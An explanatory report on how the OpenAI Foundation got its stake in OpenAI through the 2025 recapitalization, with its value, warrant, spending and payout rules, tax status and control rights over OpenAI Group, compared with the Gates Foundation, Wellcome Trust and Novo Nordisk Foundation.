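# The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI compared with the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust

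## What OpenAI's nonprofit gave up and what it received

The OpenAI Foundation is the American nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It was founded in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. After this reorganization, which OpenAI calls a recapitalization, the Foundation held about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion.

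That sum made the OpenAI Foundation, a charity with little history of giving, comparable in wealth to the Gates Foundation, the grantmaker set up by Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates, and the Wellcome Trust, a London-based funder of health research. The OpenAI Foundation got its fortune by exchanging an older, more unusual claim on OpenAI's profits for ordinary shares, not as a gift, and people still disagree about whether it got a fair price.

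### The capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit because they did not want a commercial company, especially Google, to build AGI. Donors gave it $130.5 million, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and nonprofit groups opposing the later restructuring. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than donations would cover. They created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept control.

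Investors in the subsidiary got a right to profits up to a cap instead of ordinary shares, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* gives the cap as 100 times the value of the original holding. At that cap, someone who invested $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

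In 2019 the nonprofit's claim to the residual value, meaning whatever was left after investors and employees received what they were owed, looked like its most valuable asset. OpenAI's announcement of the subsidiary, quoted in Not For Private Gain, said that success should create "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and employees. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit kept all the residual value and that AGI technologies were reserved for it to govern. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, accordingly gave Microsoft no rights to AGI.

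### From the first plan to the closing

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that this nonprofit's beneficiaries are all of humanity. California Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated separately.

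OpenAI published its plan that December. A public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would give up control of the business, but it would hold shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. In January 2025 the press reported that its stake would be worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calculates that this would be about 19% of the company at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 9% at the $340 billion valuation that OpenAI was then seeking from new investors.

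On May 5, 2025, OpenAI reversed its position on control and announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge (OpenAI, 2025). It credited the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI would still remove the caps on profits. Altman wrote to employees that capped profits had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Everyone would now hold stock, a change Altman described as a simplification and "not a sale".

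The price rose over the following months. In September, board chair Taylor (2025) said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, and announced a non-binding memorandum with Microsoft. The deal closed on October 28, 2025, after Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta agreed not to fight the plan in court. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) put the stake at about $130 billion.

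OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the split at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. Fortune valued Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion, which is consistent with a $500 billion valuation for the company. At that valuation, the 9% to 19% under discussion in January would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. The Foundation's stake is therefore worth more than it would have been in January because both its share and the company's valuation are higher.

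The Foundation also lost the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. That exclusion had left OpenAI free to build AGI and then decide not to sell it. Microsoft's access now runs through 2032 and covers models that reach AGI, once an independent panel has verified the milestone. The restructuring agreements with the two states set out in detail what control the Foundation kept.

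### The warrant

Besides its shares, the Foundation holds a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. According to OpenAI, the Foundation can obtain them if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

At the closing, the foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. If the number of shares stayed constant, the share price would reach the trigger, ten times its level at the closing, when the company was worth about $5 trillion. Growing tenfold in 15 years takes about 16.6% a year. But OpenAI keeps selling new shares, and each sale raises the company value that corresponds to a given share price. With 20% more shares, a tenfold price would mean a $6 trillion company.

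As OpenAI describes it, the condition is tested at expiration, so the Foundation would receive nothing extra if the share price reached twelve times its starting level by 2035 but fell back to eight times by 2040. Not For Private Gain read the condition more loosely, as a tenfold rise at any point within the 15 years.

Past the trigger, the Foundation receives more equity the further the share price rises above the set price. OpenAI's page does not give a formula, but a common arrangement called cashless exercise would work this way. If a warrant covers N shares at a set price K, and the market price at expiry is S, the holder gives up enough shares to pay for the rest and keeps N × (S − K)/S. That is close to zero just above the trigger, half of N at twice the set price, and three quarters of N at four times the set price. If the Foundation's warrant works like this, it would yield little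 at a valuation of $5 trillion and much more at $10 trillion. The amount depends on N, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

### The stake since the closing

The New York Times obtained the Foundation's 2025 tax filing in December 2026, giving the public its first official accounts since the deal. According to the newspaper's report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the nonprofit had only about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it had $167 billion, of which OpenAI equity made up roughly $140.2 billion and rights to further shares the other $26.8 billion. The 26% stake does not include those rights. They are probably the warrant, since a Chinese report of the same filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), describes the holdings as equity and warrants. If so, about a sixth of the $167 billion is an estimate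 of what a payout in 2040 might be worth, and the Foundation will get nothing from it if OpenAI's share price is too low.

The equity has gained value since. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, which lifted the Foundation's stake to over $180 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that the round finished at $122 billion and a valuation of $852 billion. In September the coalition behind the open letter put the stake at close to $200 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had received $11 billion in another round on November 6, with up to $9 billion more to follow. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar,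 said this round valued the company at almost one and a half times its March valuation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026).

The Foundation now holds about 21% of OpenAI, based on published figures. OpenAI's February announcement gave no percentage but valued the stake at "over" $180 billion, and $180 billion is about 21% of the company's $852 billion value. This is a low estimate because the stake is worth more than $180 billion. When OpenAI sells new shares at the going price, the Foundation's percentage falls but the value of its existing shares doesn't change.

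A high estimate of the Foundation's share is about 23%, or $190 billion out of $817 billion. This assumes that the Foundation still had its full 26%, worth $190 billion, before the round. It also leaves out $35 billion of Amazon's investment, which according to Bloomberg depends on a stock market listing or a technological milestone, so Amazon may not have received any shares for it yet. The November round lowers the estimate by a few tenths of a percentage point at most. So the Foundation probably owns between 21% and 23% of OpenAI Group, or somewhat less if the company has issued many shares to employees. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake is worth roughly $260 billion to $290 billion, not counting the warrant.

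A shareholder table that circulated online in April 2026 gives the Foundation a higher percentage, 25.8%, according to MEXC's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Is Out* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's site. Someone appears to have compiled the table from public filings and secondary-market data. It values Microsoft's holding at about $228 billion, which is 27% of $852 billion. Both percentages are almost exactly those of October 2025, which is hard to reconcile with such a large sale of new shares.

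By these valuations, the share price has roughly doubled since the closing. The value of the old shares rose from $500 billion to $730 billion, and the share price then rose by nearly half again. To finish at ten times its price at the closing, as the warrant requires, the share price now has to grow by a little under 12% a year for the remaining 14 years.

### The dispute over price

Several parties checked the terms on the nonprofit's behalf. Jennings wanted the review to ensure, as one of its three aims, that the nonprofit was treated fairly in financial terms. The Delaware Department of Justice reports that Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser. California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI relies on the terms being fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. OpenAI's board took advice from its own financial advisers, whom OpenAI also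 describes as independent, and approved the terms unanimously. But Delaware's announcement gave no dollar value for what the nonprofit gave up, so outsiders cannot compare that with what it received.

The critics' main complaint concerns the nonprofit's right to all profits above the caps, which was the valuable part of what it gave up. Its direct stake in the old company was small, about 2% by press reports from 2023, so its new 26% stake looks like a large gain only if that right is left out. Not For Private Gain argues that nobody outside OpenAI can price the right, because the company has not disclosed the caps in force at the end or the full terms of the warrant that partly replaces it. The paper would accept the exchange if the shares and the warrant together matched the expected value of the old claim, calculated from the financial projections that OpenAI shows its investors. It considers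 this unlikely and calls any other outcome "a loss for the public".

How the old and new terms compare depends heavily on the undisclosed caps. In a simplified calculation, if the caps on all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the nonprofit would collect 2% of payouts up to that sum and everything beyond it under the old terms, compared with 26% of all payouts under the new ones, excluding the warrant.

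| Total paid out to owners over time | Nonprofit's part, old terms | Nonprofit's part, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.32 trillion | $340 billion | $343 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.02 trillion | $780 billion |

The two claims are worth the same when payouts exceed the caps by about a third. The Foundation gains from the exchange if payouts are lower than that, and loses an enormous amount if they are far higher. The warrant would return some of that loss, but only if the share price passes its trigger, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it would return.

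OpenAI's side argues that the top rows are the realistic ones. If many companies build AGI, as Altman wrote in May 2025, competition will keep any one of them from earning enough to exceed the caps. The shares also have value now, whereas the old claim might have paid nothing for decades. Taylor presented the deal as a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". And the caps may have been costing the company money. Not For Private Gain cites reports that recent investors had made their funding conditional on removing them. If so, keeping the caps would have meant a smaller OpenAI. The April shareholder table gives the modest view some support, since MEXC put Microsoft's gain at 17 times its investment, far below a hundredfold. But a hundredfold cap may not have applied to Microsoft, and if its real cap was much lower, the nonprofit's claim was closer to paying out than the comparison suggests.

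The modest view fits poorly with the warrant, which pays off only if OpenAI's value reaches $5 trillion or more. OpenAI's accounts apparently value the warrant at $26.8 billion. The nonprofit's old claim would have paid the most in outcomes of this size, so any estimate of what it gave up has to include them.

Musk challenged OpenAI's turn toward profit in Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in spring 2026 but has not undone the exchange. OpenAI Group was still selling shares as a public benefit corporation that November, and Deutscher reports that it plans to go public in 2027. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that it had already submitted a confidential draft of its registration papers to the US securities regulator in June. A public version would have to name every holder of more than 5% of the shares and state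 how many shares are subject to outstanding warrants. That would settle the Foundation's percentage and probably the size of N, though not necessarily the old caps.

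## How the stake compares with the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust

OpenAI was the first to compare its nonprofit with other philanthropies. In September 2025, Taylor wrote that the planned stake would make the nonprofit "one of the most well-resourced philanthropic organizations in the world", and when the deal closed in October he called it "one of the best resourced philanthropic organizations ever". Journalists then compared it with specific foundations. Business Insider's *OpenAI just created one of the richest charities in the world* (2025) compared it with the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Danish charity that controls the maker of the weight-loss drug Ozempic. The article also reported that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had cited the Novo Nordisk Foundation as an example of what OpenAI was trying to do.

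In its December 1, 2026 report on the 2025 tax filing, The New York Times ranked the OpenAI Foundation as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. According to the passages that Slashdot quotes, the foundation's $167 billion exceeded the net assets of Harvard University and of the hospitals affiliated with Kaiser Permanente. It also exceeded those of the two biggest private foundations, the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation.

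The Wellcome Trust is smaller than any of these. It once owned a whole drug company and chose to sell it, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has kept its stake in OpenAI.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Gates Foundation | Wellcome Trust | Novo Nordisk Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $167 billion (December 2025) | $77.6 billion (press figure, March 2026) | £37.6 billion, about $50 billion (September 2024) | DKK 1,060 billion, about $148 billion (December 2024) |
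| Main holdings | Unlisted OpenAI shares and rights to more | Diversified, largely listed shares and bonds | Diversified, including much private equity | Novo Nordisk shares, plus other investments |
| Yearly spending | $41 million granted in 2025; at least $1 billion planned for the year to March 2027 | About $9 billion budgeted for 2026 | About £1.6 billion planned | About DKK 10 billion awarded in 2024 |
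| Spending as a share of assets | 0.02% in 2025; 0.6% under the plan | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Legal minimum | None | About 5% of investment assets a year | No fixed percentage | No fixed percentage |
| Control of an operating company | Yes, OpenAI Group | No | No, not since 1995 | Yes, Novo Nordisk |

The Gates figure comes from Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026). The Danish foundation's figure is from 2024 and is now too high, because Novo Nordisk's share price fell by about half during 2025. Without the $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, the OpenAI Foundation's total would have been a little below that 2024 figure.

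### Selling the assets

The Gates Foundation could turn most of its endowment into cash within months, at close to its stated value. Wellcome would need longer because it holds a lot of private equity, but it owns stakes in many funds and companies and can sell some while keeping others. Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in one unlisted company. Vox says the shares are fairly illiquid, which limits how quickly the Foundation can give money away.

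The stake's stated value is also less certain than it looks. OpenAI's valuation applies the price investors paid for new shares to every share, so it doesn't show what anyone would pay for the Foundation's whole block at once. A stock market listing would help, but only gradually. Jones reports in *Enterprise Foundations*, a post on charity law, that OpenAI hopes to raise at least $60 billion from its listing. That would be one of the largest share sales in history, but it is less than a quarter of the stake's value at the November 2026 valuation.

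Selling a few percent a year would be much easier. Five percent of $167 billion is about $8.4 billion, less than the $11 billion that new investors had put into OpenAI by November 6. Some of those investors might have bought the Foundation's shares instead of new ones, though the company would then have raised less. The Foundation could also give shares directly to other charities. The $167 billion shouldn't be treated as cash, because the stake is illiquid, but that does little to explain why the budget is $1 billion.

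Charities that control companies sometimes also face a legal obstacle to selling their shares, even when the shares trade every day. In 2002 the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company and supports a school for needy children tried to sell its controlling stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, arguing that a sale could devastate the company's home town, and won a preliminary injunction. The trustees then abandoned the sale. A study that Jones quotes found that Hershey's share price rose over 25% more than expected when the trust announced the sale, and fell nearly 12% relative to expectations after the cancellation.

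The OpenAI Foundation has more freedom to sell shares than the Hershey trustees had, because its right to appoint directors comes from a separate class of stock and not from the size of its stake. It can sell ordinary shares to pay for grants and still appoint the board.

### What the Foundation has spent

OpenAI's nonprofit was once a research laboratory. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit business. For 2024, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* shows one employee, $4,433 in donations and $7.6 million in grants.

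Nearly all of the $41 million granted in 2025 came from one program, the People-First AI Fund. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the fund gave $40.5 million to 208 organizations, an average of about $195,000 each, for work such as job training for young people and mental health support for veterans. Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, called the sum "embarrassingly small" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). One recipient, the community organizing network PICO California, got $450,000 after a fairly light application process. PICO California belongs to a coalition that criticizes OpenAI, and its director said the grant put no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities.

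When the deal closed, OpenAI announced a far larger sum of $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against the risks of AI. The commitment has no end date. Spread over three years, it would match the 5% rule on $167 billion, but over ten years it would come to $2.5 billion a year, or 1.5%.

The first annual budget came in March 2026. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, wrote that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including early spending toward the $25 billion. The plan has four parts:

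- Life sciences: research on Alzheimer's disease, open health datasets, and treatments for deadly diseases that get too little funding. Jacob Trefethen, who oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, leads this work.
- AI resilience: the effects of AI on children, defenses against biological threats, and independent safety testing of AI models. Its head is Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders.
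- Jobs and the economy: practical responses to the changes AI brings to work, which the Foundation was still discussing with unions, economists and small business owners.
- Community programs: further grants to local nonprofits.

The Foundation has since approved grants at about the planned rate. 凤凰网 reported on December 4, 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The approvals include a second round of the People-First AI Fund, for which the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 recipients in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The recipients share $50 million and may use any company's AI tools or none.

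### Measuring the spending against 5%

A US private foundation such as the Gates Foundation must pay out about 5% of the value of its investment assets each year. Not For Private Gain (2026) applies this standard to the OpenAI Foundation and finds the $1 billion plan far too small, at less than 1% of a stake then worth close to $200 billion. It finds the slow start especially odd because Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and if the technology is that close, money for preparing society is most useful now.

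The figure for 2025 makes the Foundation look worse than it should. The Foundation received its shares on October 28, nine weeks before the end of the year, and a private foundation in its position would not have owed 5% of their full value for 2025. Under the rule, an asset counts only for the part of the year in which the foundation holds it, and the foundation has until the end of the following year to pay. A private foundation that held $167 billion in shares for 65 days would have owed about $1.5 billion, due by the end of 2026. The grants approved in 2026 total two thirds of that amount, and the grants paid total less.

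The allowance for a late start no longer applies for 2026. The stake has gained value since the end of 2025, so a private foundation with the same stake would have to pay out more than $8.4 billion by the end of 2027. The Foundation will fall far short of that amount unless it multiplies its spending in 2027.

One defense of a slow start is that giving away billions well takes experience and staff. Coefficient Giving, a much older organization, directed about $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025 and first passed $1 billion in a single year in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and by September it still had no chief executive, according to Not For Private Gain. This defense is reasonable for the first year or two, though the Foundation could have started hiring sooner.

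The other defense is that the Foundation can give more by waiting. OpenAI's share price roughly doubled in the year after the deal, so a share kept for that year could then fund about twice as many grants. But the argument depends on the price continuing to rise, and a foundation that expects AGI soon has less time in which its grants can matter. The Foundation could also have paid out 5% and still had far more than it started with.

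The Gates Foundation spends well above the American minimum because it plans to use up its endowment and close by the end of 2045. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has no fixed minimum, gave away only about 1% of its assets in 2024. That is closer to the OpenAI Foundation's planned rate than to the American minimum, but unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has a record of large, regular grants.

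### Why the 5% rule does not apply

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity under US tax law, not a private foundation. The distinction depends mainly on where an organization gets its income. A charity can qualify as public if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the general public, government or other public charities.

OpenAI easily passed the public support test in its 2024 tax return. Over the previous five years, the nonprofit had received $7.69 million in gifts and $1.18 million in interest and similar income, which put its public support at 86.75%. The test excludes any amount a private donor gives above 2% of total support, which was about $177,000 in this case. OpenAI excluded nothing under this rule, so most of the gift money probably came from other public charities.

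The $167 billion stake barely affects the result of the public support test, which counts income, not wealth. Shares that pay no dividend add nothing to the calculation, and the form also excludes profits from selling them. A nonprofit that received less than $8 million in gifts over five years can therefore own the largest charitable fortune in the country and still count as publicly supported.

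Interest does count, however, which could become a problem as the Foundation raises cash for its grants. Keeping $1 billion in the bank at 4% would earn it $40 million in a year. Adding that to the 2020–2024 figures would cut public support to about 16%. A charity can still qualify with as little as 10% if other facts show its public character, and passing the test in one year also covers the next. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity after the recapitalization. It may have to rely on different grounds once large sums pass through its accounts.

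If the Foundation lost this status, it would face limits on owning businesses as well as a higher payout. Congress introduced these limits for private foundations in 1969. According to the tax agency's summary, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, a private foundation and its insiders, such as its directors and major donors, may together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit rises to 35% if an unrelated party effectively controls the company, and a foundation may always keep a holding of up to 2%. The tax on holdings above the limit starts at 10% of the excess and rises to 200% if the foundation does not sell.

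If the tax rules simply counted shares, the OpenAI Foundation's 21% to 23% stake would be only slightly over the limit. But they normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and only the Foundation can appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, so the Foundation would probably count as holding nearly all the voting stock. The 35% limit would not help, because the Foundation itself would be the controlling party. Selling a few percent of the shares would not be enough to comply, and the Foundation would have to give up control of OpenAI.

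In 2018, Congress made an exception to the limit on how much of a company a foundation may own. It applies to foundations that own all of a company's voting stock, provided that all the profits go to charity. The OpenAI Foundation can't use it because OpenAI has outside investors. The ordinary rules do allow a foundation to keep most of its wealth in one company, as the Lilly Endowment does with shares of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, but the endowment owns only about a tenth of the company.

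### Control of the company

The Gates Foundation has never controlled Microsoft. Bill Gates made a fortune there and gave much of it away, and the trust that manages the foundation's endowment has held well under 1% of Microsoft's shares in recent years. A ranking by assets captures most of what matters about the foundation, because its influence comes mostly from its grants.

The Wellcome Trust, by contrast, started out owning an entire company, which the drug manufacturer Henry Wellcome left to it in his will when he died in 1936. The trust sold about a quarter of the shares to the public in 1986. A second sale in 1992 raised more than £2 billion and cut its holding to about 40%. In 1995 the trust sold the rest to a rival, Glaxo, in a takeover worth about £9 billion. The company's managers opposed the bid, but it was hard to stop because the trust held so many shares and had agreed to accept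 unless someone offered more.

The sale gave Wellcome a diversified endowment and ended its say over the company. That suited a charity set up to fund medical research, which it could do with money from any source. California followed a similar model in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy recounts that those conversions created independent grantmakers, such as the California Endowment, with boards separate from the companies' boards. The OpenAI Foundation has a reason to keep its say over OpenAI, because its mission concerns the technology the company is building. If it sold its entire stake and gave up its right to appoint directors, it would have more money to spend but no direct power over how OpenAI develops AGI.

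Novo Nordisk is the closest model of the three. Its foundation owns about 28% of the drugmaker's capital, close to the OpenAI Foundation's original 26%, but holds about 77% of the votes because its A shares carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded B shares. The foundation's statutes forbid it to sell the A shares. Danish law permits this arrangement, and other European companies, including Carlsberg and Rolex, have similar owners.

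Critics quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy say the OpenAI Foundation resembles the Novo Nordisk Foundation only up to a point, because the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and long-established norms of transparency. The OpenAI Foundation shares nearly all its directors with OpenAI Group. But the contrast has weakened. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced they would leave after a dispute with the foundation over how much of the board to replace. The next month, the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company. The foundation changed the leadership of one of Europe's largest companies although it owned only a minority of its capital, in a year when the value of that holding had dropped sharply.

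Charities control businesses for two main reasons, according to a *Yale Journal on Regulation* article that Jones quotes. Some want steady income for their charitable work, while others want the business itself to serve a social purpose. Novo Nordisk's foundation fits the first description fairly well, though its statutes also direct it to give the company a stable base. OpenAI says its foundation does both, funding grants from a rising share price and keeping AGI development safe and beneficial. The two aims can conflict, for example when delaying a model would lower the shares' value.

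Rankings by assets cover only the first aim, because they measure how much the OpenAI Foundation could eventually give but not how much power it has over OpenAI. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, made a similar point to Beaty, saying that people focus on whether the wealth serves charity, but that it is just as important whether OpenAI's products serve humanity. If the shares lost 90% of their value, the Foundation would drop far down the list of rich charities, but it would still appoint every director of OpenAI Group.

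## The case that the nonprofit still controls OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, called Class N common stock, and through contracts with the company. The rights these give the Foundation do not depend on how much of the company it owns. OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware argue that these rights keep the nonprofit in charge, above all on safety, even though other shareholders own more than three quarters of the company.

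OpenAI treated control and ownership as separate matters before the deal closed. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would control the new company and also become a significant shareholder in it. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the detailed terms, and Delaware's statement of no objection has largely the same ones.

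### Class N stock

As long as the Foundation holds its Class N stock in OpenAI Group, its board has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors and can also remove them. Ordinary shares give their owners part of the Group's value but no power to appoint directors, so Microsoft can't appoint any, even though it owned slightly more ordinary stock than the Foundation at the closing. Novo Nordisk's foundation also has more power than its share of the capital would suggest, but it has to outvote other shareholders, whereas the OpenAI Foundation needs only a vote of its own board.

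A company's board hires and dismisses the chief executive. If OpenAI's managers abandoned the mission, the Foundation could replace the directors, and the new directors could replace the managers. Other shareholders also have a limited right to remove directors, but only the Foundation can appoint replacements.

The Foundation can still appoint OpenAI's whole board, although its percentage stake has fallen since the closing. Selling new shares doesn't weaken this power, and nothing in the memorandum ends the Class N rights when OpenAI lists its shares on a stock exchange.

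The stock also gives the Foundation a veto over some decisions. OpenAI Group needs its prior written approval to:

- change the company's corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article on the mission in its certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some uses of Class B common stock, such as paying for acquisitions;
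- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that would disproportionately harm the holder of Class N stock.

The last three protect the power to appoint directors. Without them, the Group's board could issue Class N stock to someone else or give other shares a vote, and the Foundation would lose control of the company. The veto over sales prevents any buyer from taking over OpenAI without the Foundation's consent. But the list leaves out most of what a company does. The Group can launch products, set prices and sell ordinary shares to investors without asking the Foundation.

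### The mission-only rule

Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' interests as well as the public benefit. Not For Private Gain therefore objected in May 2025 that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the mission first unless its certificate of incorporation gave them one.

The final certificate requires directors to decide safety and security issues based only on the mission, without considering the financial interests of shareholders or anyone else. Delaware law allows this rule because a certificate of incorporation can change how a board runs its company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings wanted to stop the company's financial interests from diluting its safety mission. The rule is in the same article as the mission, so the Group can't remove it without the Foundation's approval.

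Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger of releasing the model early, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore the loss to shareholders. They would still have to judge what benefits humanity, and they could argue that a delay would harm the mission, for example because patients would wait longer for a useful medical tool or because a less careful competitor would get ahead.

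The rule also covers only safety and security. When directors decide on pricing or advertising, they balance the mission against profit, as directors of any public benefit corporation would. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests might also conflict with its mission. OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as safety and security matters, though the agreements include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides.

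### The Safety and Security Committee

This committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the Group's, and oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. Zico Kolter, its chair, directed Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department when OpenAI announced his appointment to the board.

The agreements call for a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release or require the company to reduce a risk, even when the model meets OpenAI's own standards. Those standards are set out in the company's Preparedness Framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the safeguards each level requires. The committee could also stop a model that is dangerous in a way the framework's thresholds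 don't measure.

The committee's chair, Kolter, cannot be a director of the Group but can attend all meetings of its board and committees. He receives the information that the Group's directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive about AI safety and security. The Group must also give the Foundation the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, then, the committee could have the company's engineers run extra tests on a model it was worried about.

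### When the committee and management disagree

Suppose OpenAI's managers want to release a model that has passed the company's thresholds, but the committee thinks hackers could easily get around its safeguards. The committee can ask for more tests, require better safeguards before it approves the release, or refuse. It has to judge by the mission alone, so the managers can't justify the release by pointing to lost sales, but they can argue that the committee has misjudged the danger or that the benefits to the public outweigh it.

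The managers can't overrule the committee. The Group's board can do so only if the dispute turns out not to concern safety or security. If the company released the model anyway, it would breach its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation could then sue or replace the Group's directors.

The Foundation's full board is a more serious rival to the committee. It created the committee and could presumably narrow its authority or change its members. The memorandum requires the board to notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but not before changing its members. Directors who used these powers to rescue a profitable launch would violate their duty to the mission.

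An investor who lost money because of the delay would have a weak case. Delaware law lets shareholders who own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance interests as required. Here the certificate requires directors to ignore shareholders' interests, so the investor would probably have to show that the dispute was not about safety.

If the committee made the opposite mistake and approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, outsiders would find the decision harder to challenge. The public would generally have to rely on the attorneys general to act. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene because the committee's members would have breached their duty to the mission.

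### Evidence that the committee uses its powers

Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman on May 12, 2026, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

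This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever the company sends it. Each delay had a commercial cost, which the company accepted. But Kolter is an OpenAI director and was testifying in a case about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, so he had a reason to present the committee as effective. The public doesn't know when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what caused them. Because nobody resisted the delays, the testimony can't show what would happen if the committee blocked a release that management badly wanted.

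The Foundation has since appointed someone who is likely to use these powers. Paul Christiano joined its board and the committee in September 2026. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable.

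A company that wanted a compliant committee probably would not have chosen someone with these views. Like Kolter, Christiano attends the Group's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsh review of the deal's first year, accepts that his appointment met the states' requirement for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board.

### Why the boards overlap

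Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board. OpenAI says this overlap is meant to make the mission and commercial success advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance".

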